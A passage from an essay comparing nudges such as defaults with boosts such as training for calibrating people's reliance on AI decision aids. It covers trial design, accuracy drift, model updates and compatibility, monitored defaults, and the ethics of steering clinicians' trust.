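Training for a decision aid could easily have the same flaw. Suppose a hospital teaches radiologists to interpret their software's confidence scores, and a manager opens the course by saying that the software outperforms most radiologists. If the radiologists then accept more of its advice, they may have learned to read the scores or may be doing what the manager seems to want.

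It isn't obvious what equal effort would mean, because a default takes none of the user's time and training takes a lot. Researchers could give the default group an unrelated lesson of the same length, which would isolate the effect of what the trained group learned. An employer might prefer to know what each intervention achieves for the same total cost, including staff time. A default could do better than training when total cost is equal but worse when both groups spend the same time on lessons.

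### What remains after the intervention ends?

Measuring only immediate effects puts boosts at a disadvantage, since their supporters expect the effects to last longer than those of nudges. Caballero and Ploner therefore brought people back after a week in *Boosting or nudging energy consumption?* (2022). In their experiment, 429 people in the UK divided energy points among five rooms of a virtual apartment. They searched for a hidden best setting, which earned 450 units per round, by moving sliders and watching their earnings change.

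For the default group, the sliders started at a setting that earned about 300 units. The boost group received a short decision tree, which told them to keep moving a slider in one direction while earnings rose and then go on to the next slider. The researchers recruited people from higher- and lower-income households separately:

| Average earnings compared with the control group | Default | Decision tree |
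|---|---|---|
| Higher-income participants | +3.6% | +3.7% |
| Lower-income participants | +7.6% | −2.9% |

Among lower-income participants, the default group did significantly better than the decision tree group. Caballero and Ploner attribute the income differences mainly to scores on a short test of reasoning and numeracy. The tree hurt performance mostly on the first of three simulated days, and the gap then narrowed. Participants also rarely reopened the tree after reading the instructions, so the experiment tested a brief instruction more than a practiced skill.

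The default also differed from a typical pre-filled answer. Only 16.5% of the choices in that group matched the default, which suggests that people mostly started from it and improved on it. A busy doctor might not do the same with a pre-filled diagnosis.

A week later, 206 people played again without help. Caballero and Ploner report signs that the first session's interventions influenced play in the second, and suggest that combining nudges and boosts may be best for both quick results and lasting habits. However, they didn't invite the control group back. Every group had improved with practice in the first session, so they could compare the default with the tree but couldn't tell whether either had left people better off than practice alone would have.

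Some evidence comes from real workplaces and homes. Van Roekel and colleagues compared a nudge and a boost for hand hygiene among hospital nurses in 2022. The boost improved nurses' understanding of infection risks, and Herzog and Hertwig cite it as one of the few boosts shown to work in the field. Its effect also appeared to last longer than the nudge's, though Caballero and Ploner describe this evidence as preliminary. Paunov and Grüne-Yanoff's 2023 comparison, on household energy use, is another of the few studies to examine long-term effects.

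Even a lasting improvement in hand hygiene would be limited evidence about decision aids, because following an aid more often may not be better, whereas following a hygiene rule more often nearly always is.

### A trial for decision aids

A trial that could decide the question would follow the judge-advisor design and use past cases with known answers, such as old X-rays, so that wrong decisions harmed no one. The participants should be trained professionals, because underreliance seems most likely among them.

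Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. One would get the aid's advice as a default, another would get training to recognize cases where the aid tends to fail, a third would get both, and the last would get neither. The two groups without the training would take an equally long course on an unrelated feature of the software.

The training should include both cases where people should accept the advice and cases where they should override it, and the instructor should not suggest that people generally accept too little. To check whether the training still implies that people should accept more advice, the researchers could add a fifth group that is told only to follow the aid unless they have a specific reason not to. If the trained group accepts no more correct advice and rejects no more wrong advice than this group, the training probably didn't teach a skill.

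The trial would have four stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Everyone sees the advice with no default or training | Whether participants underrely at all |
| Intervention | Each group gets its default, training, both or neither | Immediate effects |
| Removal | Participants return months later and work without the default or further training | What lasts |
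| Unannounced change | The aid becomes more accurate for half of each group and less accurate for the other half | Whether people adjust |

At every stage, researchers would record separately how often people accept right and wrong advice when they disagree with the aid. The 70/80 example, with its 24 pieces of right advice and 14 of wrong advice, illustrates why. These hypothetical results assume that the default raises acceptance only while it is in place and that the training teaches a lasting skill:

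| Group | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Overall acceptance | Accuracy during intervention | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 30% | 30% | 73% | 73% |
| Default | 80% | 80% | 80% | 78% | 73% |
| Training | 60% | 20% | 45% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Both | 85% | 50% | 72% | 83.4% | 81.6% |

If a trial measured only acceptance, the default would appear to beat training by 80% to 45%, even though the trained group made better decisions. The results would count against training if trained people accepted 45% of right advice and 45% of wrong advice. Their overall acceptance would be the same as in the table, but their accuracy would be only 74.5%, and the training would have worked like a weak nudge.

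The group that gets both the default and the training would show whether the default interferes with learning. People whose answers are already filled in may get less practice at judging the advice. If so, this group would do worse than the training-only group once the default was removed.

Researchers could test competence directly by asking people to predict which cases the aid will get wrong. Understanding and behavior don't always change together. Herzog and Hertwig describe a trial in which patients with chronic pain learned about the risks of opioids from either an interactive simulation or a fact box. Both formats can improve understanding of the risks, but nine months later, patients who had used the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. The trial also shows that a nine-month follow-up is feasible.

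In the last stage, the aid has to get better for some participants and worse for others. If it only got worse, people who stubbornly rejected its advice would appear to have good judgment. In the 70/80 example, if the aid's accuracy fell to 60%, the aid would be right in 18 disagreements and the person in 28. If it rose to 90%, the aid would be right in 27 and the person in 7. People who are keeping track should accept less advice when the aid gets worse and more when it gets better. They need outcome feedback to do this, and it would have to be the same for every group. The researchers would tell participants about the change afterwards.

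The trial would have to be fairly large. In 100 cases, a person in the 70/80 example gets about 14 chances to accept wrong advice when their own answer was right. Suppose people's true rates of accepting it have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Measuring each rate from only 14 cases adds random error of up to about 13 points, which brings the total standard deviation to √(20² + 13²) ≈ 24. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

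2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 24² / 10² ≈ 90 people.

Detecting whether the default changes the effect of training by 10 points would take about twice as many people per group, or roughly 720 across the four main groups, before allowing for people who don't return. Few hospitals could recruit that many radiologists on their own, so the trial would probably need several. Herzog and Hertwig recommend that researchers work in larger teams to share the cost of long-term studies.

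## Which approach holds up when the tool changes?

Neither nudges nor boosts hold up against every change in a decision aid. A nudge such as a default keeps steering people toward the aid's answers after the aid gets worse, unless somebody changes the default. A boost such as training protects people while the aid fails in the ways they learned to recognize, but it can mislead them once the aid starts to fail in other ways. Which approach does better therefore depends on how the aid's accuracy or pattern of errors changes.

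### Three kinds of tool drift

The cases can change while the model stays the same. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues call it "dataset shift" when the mix of inputs and right answers differs between a model's training data and the cases it meets later. In covariate shift, only the inputs change, for instance when a hospital starts to admit older patients or buys a new scanner. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* describes a model for detecting hip fractures that relied partly on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray. Such a model could get worse when the hospital replaced its scanners, even though hip fractures still looked the same.

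The link between inputs and outcomes can change too. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) lists new treatment policies and the model itself as causes. If a sepsis alarm leads doctors to treat patients earlier, fewer patients with the same symptoms will die, and a model that uses those symptoms to predict deaths will start to overestimate the risk.

Using an aid can also change which cases people bring to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models how users of a language model ask it harder or different questions after seeing its answers. Suppose a chatbot gets 90% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones. A cautious new user who asks 70 easy questions out of 100 gets right answers 81% of the time. If good results encourage the user to ask 70 hard questions out of 100, the figure falls to 69%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

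A second kind of drift occurs when the developer updates the model. Updates often raise overall accuracy, but they may also introduce new errors.

Finally, an update or a change in the cases can shift an aid's errors from one kind of case to another without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose half of a clinic's scans are clear and half are blurred. An aid that was right on 90% of the clear scans and 70% of the blurred ones is now right on 70% of the clear ones and 90% of the blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is still 80%, so that figure doesn't reveal the change. A radiologist who learned to double-check the blurred scans is now double-checking the ones on which the aid makes fewer errors.

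### What drift does to accuracy

Suppose the aid in the 70/80 example falls to 60%, as in the last stage of the proposed trial, so that it is right in 18 disagreements and the person in 28. Both are right on another 42 questions and wrong on 12. If the person accepts a share *r* of the aid's answers at random when they disagree, the number of right answers is

42 + 18*r* + 28(1 − *r*) = 70 − 10*r*.

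Before the tool's accuracy fell, users' accuracy was 70 + 10*r* percent, where *r* is the proportion of the tool's advice they accepted, so accepting more advice improved accuracy. Now a default that raises acceptance from 30% to 80% lowers accuracy from 67% to 62%.

Suppose instead that training has taught the person to recognize warning signs of bad advice, so that they accept 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. If the signs still work after the aid gets worse, the person makes the right decision 73.2% of the time, which is better than they would do alone. But if the warning signs they learned stop working and they accept 65% of right and wrong advice alike, their accuracy drops to 63.5%, little better than with the default.

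| How the person treats disagreements | Aid falls to 60% | Aid stays at 80% | Aid rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Accepts 30% at random | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Accepts 80% at random, because of a default | 62% | 78% | 86% |
| Trained, and the warning signs still work | 73.2% | 83.6% | 88.8% |
| Trained, but the warning signs no longer work | 63.5% | 76.5% | 83% |
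| Always follows the aid | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The middle column also covers an aid that starts making errors on different cases but remains as accurate overall. If the warning signs become useless, the default does slightly better than training, by 78% to 76.5%. The signs may even become misleading, as they do for the radiologist who double-checks blurred scans. A person who now accepts 40% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice gets only 68.4% right, and would do better without the aid.

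Warning signs can help even if they are imperfect. When the aid is right 60% of the time, a person does better with it than alone if they are more than 28/18, or about 1.6, times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice. The trained person starts out twice as likely, so the signs can become somewhat less reliable before the person would do better alone.

### When the aid gets better

When an aid improves, caution that was reasonable can become underreliance. Someone who accepts 30% of the advice at random scores 7 percentage points lower than someone who always follows an aid that is right 80% of the time, and 14 points lower if the aid is right 90% of the time. Even the trained person, whose signs for spotting bad advice still work, now does slightly worse than someone who accepts everything, because the aid makes so few mistakes that a person following the old rules rejects too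 much good advice.

AI models have improved fast enough for this to matter. The research group Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index combines at least four test results per model, drawn from more than three dozen tests, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*. A version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 scored about 128, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leading model two years later, scored about 162. These scores can't be converted into a share of right answers in a particular clinic, but a doctor who learned to distrust chatbots in 2024 did so when the tools were much weaker than in 2026.

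People seem to revise their opinions of an aid's reliability slowly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a conservatism bias, in which users react too little to both an AI's successes and its failures. A user who sees one invented answer may keep underrating the model through many correct responses. Users would also be slow to lose trust in an aid that gets worse.

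A user who has stopped consulting an aid doesn't see its new successes. This favors opt-out use, which keeps the advice on the screen, where the user can notice the improvement. A recent track record would also help.

### Updates that make decisions worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used an online game to show that a more accurate aid can lead to worse decisions. They begin with a hypothetical doctor whose aid predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes, so she may accept them without checking.

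In the game, workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Bansal and colleagues generated the right answers at random, so workers couldn't become good at the task itself. All they could learn was when Marvin failed, for example on objects that were both blue and square. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

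Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents). A worker who knew exactly when Marvin failed could average 3.2 cents a round.

After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For one group of workers, the new version failed only on some of the objects that the old one had gotten wrong, such as small blue squares. This update improved the team's results. For another group, the update introduced new errors, and these workers did worse than those whose AI had stayed at 80%. Their results stabilized once they had learned the new pattern of errors.

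The workers had acquired the kind of competence that boosts aim for, and the update made part of it obsolete. Someone who had learned nothing and always accepted the advice would have gained from the update, from 0 to 1 cent a round, but that is still far less than a knowledgeable worker could earn before it. The workers saw the result of every decision immediately, so relearning would probably take much longer in a clinic or a bank.

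To measure how far an update preserves what users know, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. They trained models on 200 examples, retrained them on 5,000, and averaged the scores over 500 runs:

| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Simple neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 72% | 53% |
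| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 66% | 63% |
| Whether a patient will die in the hospital | 40% | 76% |

All six models improved on a standard measure of performance, but one gave wrong answers to 60% of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly. Going from 200 training examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates make, so routine updates may cause less disruption.

A high compatibility score does not guarantee safety either. In the doctor's case, the new version makes mistakes on only 2 patients in 100. Even if the old version was right about both, the score is 93/95, or about 98%. The new errors are dangerous because they all involve patients the doctor no longer checks.

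Developers can make updates less disruptive by adding a penalty for new errors to the quantity the model minimizes in training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance.

Dissonance is the new model's loss on only the cases the old model got right, and λ sets its weight. Bansal and colleagues found that developers could gain some compatibility while giving up little accuracy, but that gaining much more meant a large drop in accuracy. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tailored the penalty to individual users, which improved the trade-off by about 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users.

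A compatible update protects what trained users have learned, but only the developer can provide one. A hospital that buys its decision aid from a company could at least ask for the compatibility score, broken down by type of patient, before it installs a new version.

### When the cases change

According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Chiang and Yin (2021) found in *You'd Better Stop!* that people relied on a model more when the cases differed from its training data, even though the model was less accurate on them.

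Unfamiliar cases may be difficult for people too, which would make them more willing to defer when the aid is weakest. A result from experiments by Jones and colleagues fits this explanation. When students weren't confident in their own answers, an AI assistant that had been consistently wrong still changed their minds 61% of the time, despite feedback on its mistakes. Feedback about a failing aid may therefore protect people mainly when they already have a firm view.

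People also have more to contribute in unfamiliar cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) studied predictions of reoffending and of people's professions. They suggested that a person and an AI together are more likely to outperform either alone on unfamiliar cases, because the AI loses much of its advantage over people. Letting people explore the AI's explanations brought only limited gains and may have reinforced their biases.

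A mixture of familiar and unusual cases seems to be the hardest situation. In the experiments in *Warnings and Endorsements*, people who saw both types of case adjusted an AI's numerical predictions by too similar an amount in each, when they should have adjusted more in the unusual ones. Their answers were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than those of people who saw only one type of case. A warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by 35%, an endorsement on familiar cases by 28%, and the two together by 49%.

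A warning that a case differs from the training data is a short-term boost that keeps working as the mix of cases changes, because the software checks each new case. But it won't detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. If doctors begin to treat sepsis earlier, the same symptoms may lead to different outcomes, but no warning appears because the symptoms still resemble those in the training data.

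People may learn from warnings that a case differs from a model's training data. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) tested a score that showed how closely each case resembled that data. Participants learned to tell similar cases from dissimilar ones, most successfully with images and least with motion data. This knowledge could help them when the score is no longer available, but some of it would become outdated if the model were retrained on a wider range of cases.

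### Skills that outlast a version

Some of what people learn about an aid concerns a single version, and some of it is more general:

| What the user has learned | Example | After an update |
|---|---|---|
| Where this version fails | It misses fractures on blurred scans | The user needs to check again |
| What the aid doesn't know | It has no results from the physical examination | Still true unless the aid gets new inputs |
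| How to weigh evidence | Turning percentages into counts | Still useful |

The sepsis example shows how a general skill can stay useful when the cases change. When 10% of a clinic's walk-in patients had sepsis, a patient with the symptoms had a 47% chance of having it. If an outbreak raises the base rate to 20%, then out of 100 patients, 16 have sepsis and the symptoms, and 8 of the 80 without sepsis also have the symptoms, so the chance is now 16/24, or 67%. A clinician who knows about the outbreak and can do this calculation can see that an aid still reporting 47% is out of date, while one who learned only that 47% was correct before can't.

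General skills have a weakness too, because they don't show where a particular aid goes wrong. The trained person in the 70/80 example gets 83.6% right only by recognizing many of this aid's mistakes, and counting base rates will reveal only some of them. Knowledge of one version is more useful than general skills while that version lasts, so the choice depends partly on how often the developer updates the aid. A day-long lesson on one version may not be worth teaching if the next version arrives in a month.

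Training can also easily teach general suspicion by accident. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested training meant to make people more critical judges of an AI that detects fake hotel reviews. People in the trained groups examined eight pieces of its advice, half of them wrong, and received feedback on the faults they had found. In the study of 234 people, the training led participants to underestimate the AI and rely on it less, without making them more selective. People could easily keep that impression after the version that caused it has been replaced.

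Retesting an aid after it changes might be a more useful general skill. People can do this if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI's answers were right under four conditions that differed in how its stated confidence matched its accuracy. In all four, they got better over repeated trials at working out what the confidence figures meant. But the feedback has to cover enough cases. If the aid in the 70/80 example falls to 60%, then by the same calculation, a user needs about 120 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall behind.

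### Do users notice a change?

Users can retest an aid only if they know it has changed, and developers often don't tell them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), on people who use chatbots for emotional support, notes that users typically have no say in updates and no record of what changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity". It argues that the joint performance of a person and an aid drops after an update and then recovers, but that recovery may take longer if the person can't see how the aid's reasoning has changed. Some users may also defer to a new version just because it is new.

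When a language model is updated, even the developer may not know which answers have become worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no single signal reliably identifies them. That makes it hard to write a useful warning for users. The developer can say that the model has changed and give new test results, but can't list all the questions the model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong.

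Evidence from tools in everyday use suggests that people respond to changes they can see. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. By their last sessions with GPT-3.5, they had settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests. With GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again, about as much as new users do. These people chose to switch and knew they had done so, and the study measured how they wrote, not whether they relied on the answers. Still, the finding gives some reason to announce updates, since habits seem to loosen when people know the tool has changed.

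*The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that users' ratings of a social chatbot app rose and fell from version to version, and that reviewers often compared a new version with earlier ones. They complained about things like content filters, login problems and the chatbot's memory, which users notice directly. A radiologist, by contrast, would not see a rise in missed fractures until the outcomes came in. There is little direct evidence on how professionals' reliance changes when an aid they use at work is updated, so the best experimental evidence is still Bansal and colleagues' game.

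A display could help people notice changes as they happen. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that showing people a model's internal activity during a long conversation made them better at judging drift in its behavior. This is a short-term boost, and it requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling AI through a website or app don't usually provide.

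### How a track record goes stale

A track record can make drift harder to see. Suppose an aid has been right in 400 of its first 500 cases, and its accuracy then falls to 60%. After *m* further cases, a display that counts everything since the beginning shows on average

(400 + 0.6*m*) / (500 + *m*).

The displayed accuracy falls below 70% only after more than 500 further cases, which takes nearly two years at five cases a week. Improvement is just as slow to show. If the tool's accuracy rises to 90% instead, the displayed figure passes 85% only after more than 500 further cases.

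A display that covers only the last 50 cases reacts much sooner. On average it falls to 70% after 25 of the new cases and to 60% after 50. But it is also noisier. At 60% accuracy, its standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so it could easily show anything from 46% to 74%.

An outdated accuracy record matters because people pay attention to overall figures. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people's trust depended more on a model's stated accuracy, and on the accuracy they observed, than on its confidence in individual predictions. An outdated claim that a tool is "right in 80% of cases" might therefore influence people more than the tool's low confidence in the case at hand.

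The simplest remedy after an update is to label the old count with the previous version and start a new one. The new version then has no record, but the organization can run it on stored cases with known answers before anyone uses it. With 500 stored cases, it could calculate the new accuracy, the accuracy for each common type of case and the compatibility score in a single day. The results will look too good if the developer used the same cases in training. Stored cases also can't show how well the aid will work with newly arrived patients or scanners.

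### Defaults tied to monitored accuracy

The strongest argument for nudges is that a designer can change them at once. If a hospital discovers that its aid has become less accurate, it can remove the pre-filled answer from every doctor's screen the next day, and the doctors don't have to learn anything or know why the screen changed. But doctors trained on the old version keep their habits until each one unlearns them. If the aid improves, the hospital can extend the default just as quickly, while some doctors may stay cautious for years.

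The table follows the 70/80 example through the first 1,000 cases after the aid falls to 60%:

| Approach | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default stays in place | 62% |
| Hospital removes the default after 100 cases | 66.5% |
| Training, but the warning signs stop working | 63.5% |
| Training, and the warning signs still work | 73.2% |

The monitored default does better than outdated training. But even a hospital that removed the default immediately would reach only 67%, because removing a nudge doesn't help anyone identify the advice that is still good. Training is better whenever the warning signs still apply after the tool changes.

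The calculation also assumes that acceptance returns to 30% once the designer removes the default. But the default may have created a habit that outlasts it, as with the claims clerk who keeps typing in whatever the aid suggests. If acceptance stays at 60%, accuracy is only 64%.

A hospital also needs a rule for when to remove the default. In this example, it should do so if the aid's accuracy falls below 70%, because the doctors are right 70% of the time on their own. Suppose it removes the default whenever the aid was right in 35 or fewer of the last 50 cases. This rule has about a 5% chance of missing a fall to 60%, and about a 6% chance of removing the default when the aid is still at 80%. Over 12 separate sets of 50 cases, the chance of at least one such false alarm is slightly more than half. A rule based on 200 cases would almost never give a false alarm, but collecting the cases would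 take four times as long.

The rule works only if the hospital has an independent way to find out the right answers. If it grades the aid against the doctors' final reports, the default distorts the result. In the 70/80 example with 80% acceptance, the final report matches the aid's answer in about 92 of every 100 cases: 56 where both were right, 6 where both were wrong and 30.4 where the doctor deferred to the aid. If the aid's true accuracy falls to 60%, the reports still match in about 91 cases (42 + 12 + 36.8). The aid's apparent accuracy falls by less than 2 points when its true accuracy has fallen by 20, because the doctors are approving its mistakes.

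In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection to systems that learn which cases to leave to a person and which to an AI. Such systems need either a human prediction for every case or correct answers that don't come from the same people, and organizations often have neither. A hospital could hide the aid's advice in a random tenth of cases and have a panel of specialists review them, but filling a 50-case window would then take 500 cases.

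If the aid's errors move from one type of case to another, each type needs its own default. The radiology department with clear and blurred scans could pre-fill the aid's answer only for the type on which it has recently done well, and switch when it becomes better on the other. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* proposes something similar for moderating online content: people choose the kinds of case in which they trust the model and let it act alone on those. But narrower categories take longer to monitor. If a type makes up a tenth of all cases, the hospital again needs 500 cases to see 50 of that type, even if it learns the right answer every time. It also has to think of the types in advance to monitor them.

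People who understand the aid can sometimes fill these gaps. The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that hospitals check periodically for malfunctions and that frontline staff have a way to report a suspected shift to a committee for formal review. Staff can do this only if they know what might make the aid fail, which they don't learn from a default. For example, a technician who knew that the hip-fracture model depended on the type of scanner could report a possible problem on the day a new scanner arrived, before the hospital had any outcomes to count.

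## Which approach is a legitimate way to correct someone's trust?

Doctors may object to a hospital steering them with a default even if it makes them more accurate. Philosophers who criticize nudges mostly accept that nudges can work, but they object that a nudge bypasses a person's judgment, whereas a boost has to engage it. This is a serious objection to some ways of promoting a decision aid, but it doesn't rule out every default, and a similar objection applies to some boosts.

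### Do nudges bypass judgment?

The philosophers Hausman and Welch made the objection in 2010, in a passage Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They compared a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has fewer options but still chooses among them, while the other man keeps all his options but has less control over his own thinking. Hausman and Welch therefore find it "alarmingly intrusive" to shape people's choices in ways that weaken their control over their own evaluations, even for their own benefit.

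*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens's related worry that defaults "typically work best in the dark". Bovens suspected that employees who understood the psychology behind Save More Tomorrow might be less inclined to join.

Thaler and Sunstein reply that somebody has to arrange the choice, so some influence is unavoidable. For example, the diagnosis field on a radiologist's screen has to start either blank or filled in, and a blank field favors whatever the radiologist already thinks. The hospital may as well pick the starting point that leads to the best decisions, as long as she can easily change it.

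The argument that defaults are unavoidable is weaker for software than for cafeterias. A program can show a radiologist her own answer and the aid's side by side and require her to click one. The order might still affect her choice, but neither answer is preselected. A hospital that fills in the aid's answer instead has chosen to use a default, and it needs a better reason for doing so.

Following a default may also involve more judgment than the critics assume. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig note in *Nudge Versus Boost* (2015) that people who follow a default because they read it as a recommendation are learning something from it. For example, a radiologist might reason, perhaps soundly, that the department chose the default because the aid is usually right.

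Sunstein also considers nudges acceptable only if they make people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017) defends this test against the economist Robert Sugden, who thinks it either covers only self-control problems, a narrow range of cases, or depends on "latent preferences" and is therefore paternalistic. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that behavioral economists have found no stable ranking of preferences underlying people's mistakes, so designers can't use one as their standard.

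These difficulties matter less for many decision aids than for pensions. A saver may not know how much she will want to spend at 70, but a radiologist knows she wants to find any fracture, and there is a correct answer about whether the bone is broken. Once she learns the outcomes, she can judge whether the default helped her. In the 70/80 example, the default raised acceptance from 30% to 80%, which corrected twelve wrong decisions in every 100 and made seven correct ones wrong.

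She might gladly accept that trade, or she might mind the seven new mistakes more than the twelve old ones, because she had the right answer and changed it to match the screen. Hertwig (2017) notes in *When to consider boosting* that for people who put autonomy first, greater efficiency may not make up for errors that come from passive decisions.

### What the designer has to know

Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig compare what has to be true for each approach to work and be justified:

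| Does this have to be true? | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Users can notice their error | No | Yes |
| Users can stop themselves from making it | No | Yes |
| The designer knows users' specific goals | Yes | No |
| The designer knows how those goals vary | Yes | No |
| The designer is less prone to error than users | Yes | No |
| The designer has users' interests at heart | Yes | No |
| Users are able to learn a skill | No | Yes |
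| Users are motivated to use it | No | Yes |

The main problem for nudges in public policy is that the designer chooses one goal for people whose goals differ. When one company automatically enrolled new employees in a pension at 3% of pay, 28% ended up at that rate. With automatic enrollment at 6%, 49% ended up at 6%. A designer who picks an unsuitable rate will therefore leave many people saving at that rate. The goal is clearer for a diagnostic aid, though two doctors who both want accuracy may still disagree about how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer. For an aid that recommends treatment, patients' goals differ as much as savers' do.

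The designer's errors are a bigger concern for decision aids. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig point out that the research used to justify nudging gives no reason to think policymakers are immune to bias. Confirmation bias, for instance, can distort how they evaluate their own policies. A hospital that has just paid for an expensive aid may notice its successes more than its failures and set a default on that basis.

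People may not realize that a nudge is steering them, in which case they can't report that it is steering them badly. People who take a course can, at least in principle, notice that it is poor and ask for a better one. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig therefore think boosts depend less on the designer's good intentions than nudges do.

The table is too favorable to boosts on this point. (The paper discloses that Hertwig has contributed to the research program behind boosting.) Trainees can't spot cases that the instructor left out, even if they can spot a confusing lesson. In the study by He, Bharos and Gadiraju, trainees practiced on advice that was wrong half the time and came away underestimating the AI. A company selling a decision aid could do the opposite, teaching only with cases in which the aid was right and the doctor wrong, and its trainees would have no obvious reason to complain.

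### Hertwig's rules for choosing

Hertwig offers policymakers six rules:

1. If people lack the ability or motivation to learn a skill, a nudge is likely to be more efficient.
2. If people's goals are unknown, varied or in conflict, a boost will cause fewer errors.
3. If a nudge works only when people can't see it, it is paternalistic and not easy to reverse.
4. If governments or companies don't always act in people's interests, boosts protect people better.
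5. If the aim is lasting behavior in many settings, a boost is preferable, other things being equal.
6. If one approach may have serious unintended effects, consider the other.

He treats the first four as requirements, so an intervention that fails one can't make up for it with other advantages. The last two are part of an ordinary weighing of costs and benefits.

Hertwig disagrees with writers who think a nudge is open enough if a perceptive person could spot it. A doctor can see that a field is already filled in without knowing how this affects her. If most people can't tell how a nudge changes their behavior, they will find it hard to reverse, and if they would reject it after hearing how it works, they haven't authorized it. He favors a version of the philosopher John Rawls's publicity principle, under which officials should not adopt policies they couldn't defend in public.

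The fourth rule matters for commercial aids. Hertwig and Ryall (2020), in *Nudge versus boost*, model a policymaker who could permanently remove a bias at no cost, but whose goals may differ from those of the people affected. This policymaker may leave the bias in place to keep using it. Hertwig says it is unclear how far this applies to real policymakers. The same behavior seems at least as plausible for a company that earns money each time a user accepts a recommendation, because users who learned to judge the advice would sometimes reject it.

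The rules can conflict. Suppose doctors on a night shift use an aid whose maker profits when they accept its advice. They are too tired to learn, which favors a nudge, but they have reason to distrust whoever designs the nudge. Both rules are requirements, so neither can outweigh the other. The hospital would do better to change the situation, for example by taking control of the default from the company and having someone independent check the aid.

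### Does the label settle anything?

In *Nudge versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) argue that being a boost does not make an intervention permissible. They claim that any distinction between nudges and boosts that made this moral difference would be circular, and they reject attempts to base the distinction on typical examples or on causal mechanisms.

The track-record displays described earlier show why this reasoning is circular. One display helped radiologists see when to defer to the aid, and another advertised the aid's successes. If "boost" means a display that respects the user's judgment, we have to decide whether a display does that before we can call it a boost, so the label doesn't help us decide.

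Judging an approach's legitimacy by its mechanism is also hard, because the same screen can work through inertia on one person and reasoning on another. One doctor may accept a filled-in answer because changing it is a nuisance, while her colleague accepts it as a recommendation, and the hospital can't tell which reason applies to which doctor.

In *The ethics of boost*, Bovens (2025) agrees that calling a policy a nudge or a boost doesn't settle whether it is ethical, and says academics invented these labels for marketing. He was responding to *Moving from nudging to boosting*, in which Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025) argued for boosts. In *A reply to Luc Bovens*, they defend the labels as signals of what a policy assumes about people. They believe that treating the public as mentally deficient during the COVID-19 pandemic damaged trust in health authorities.

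Grüne-Yanoff (2018) argues in *Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* that nudges and boosts need different justifications because they change behavior in different ways, even though both are supposed to respect people's own considered views of what is good for them. This is compatible with Sims and Müller's conclusion, because calling something a boost doesn't make it permissible but does indicate what to check. A hospital that nudges doctors by setting a default should show that the aid is right more often than the doctors when they disagree. A hospital that offers training as a boost should show that the lessons are balanced and that doctors become more selective about when to rely on the aid.

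Bovens also argues that people can authorize others to nudge them. If putting the cookies out of reach counts as a boost because I do it to myself, he sees no reason why I can't ask my spouse to do it, or why voters can't authorize an elected government to nudge them. The radiologists in a department could likewise discuss a default, vote for it and review it each year. This process would partly answer the objection, set out by Schmidt, that nudges are too inconspicuous for individuals or democracies to control. Colleagues who voted against the default would still need to know about it and be able to refuse it. A software company that switches the default on in an update does so without anyone's authorization.

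### Objections to boosts

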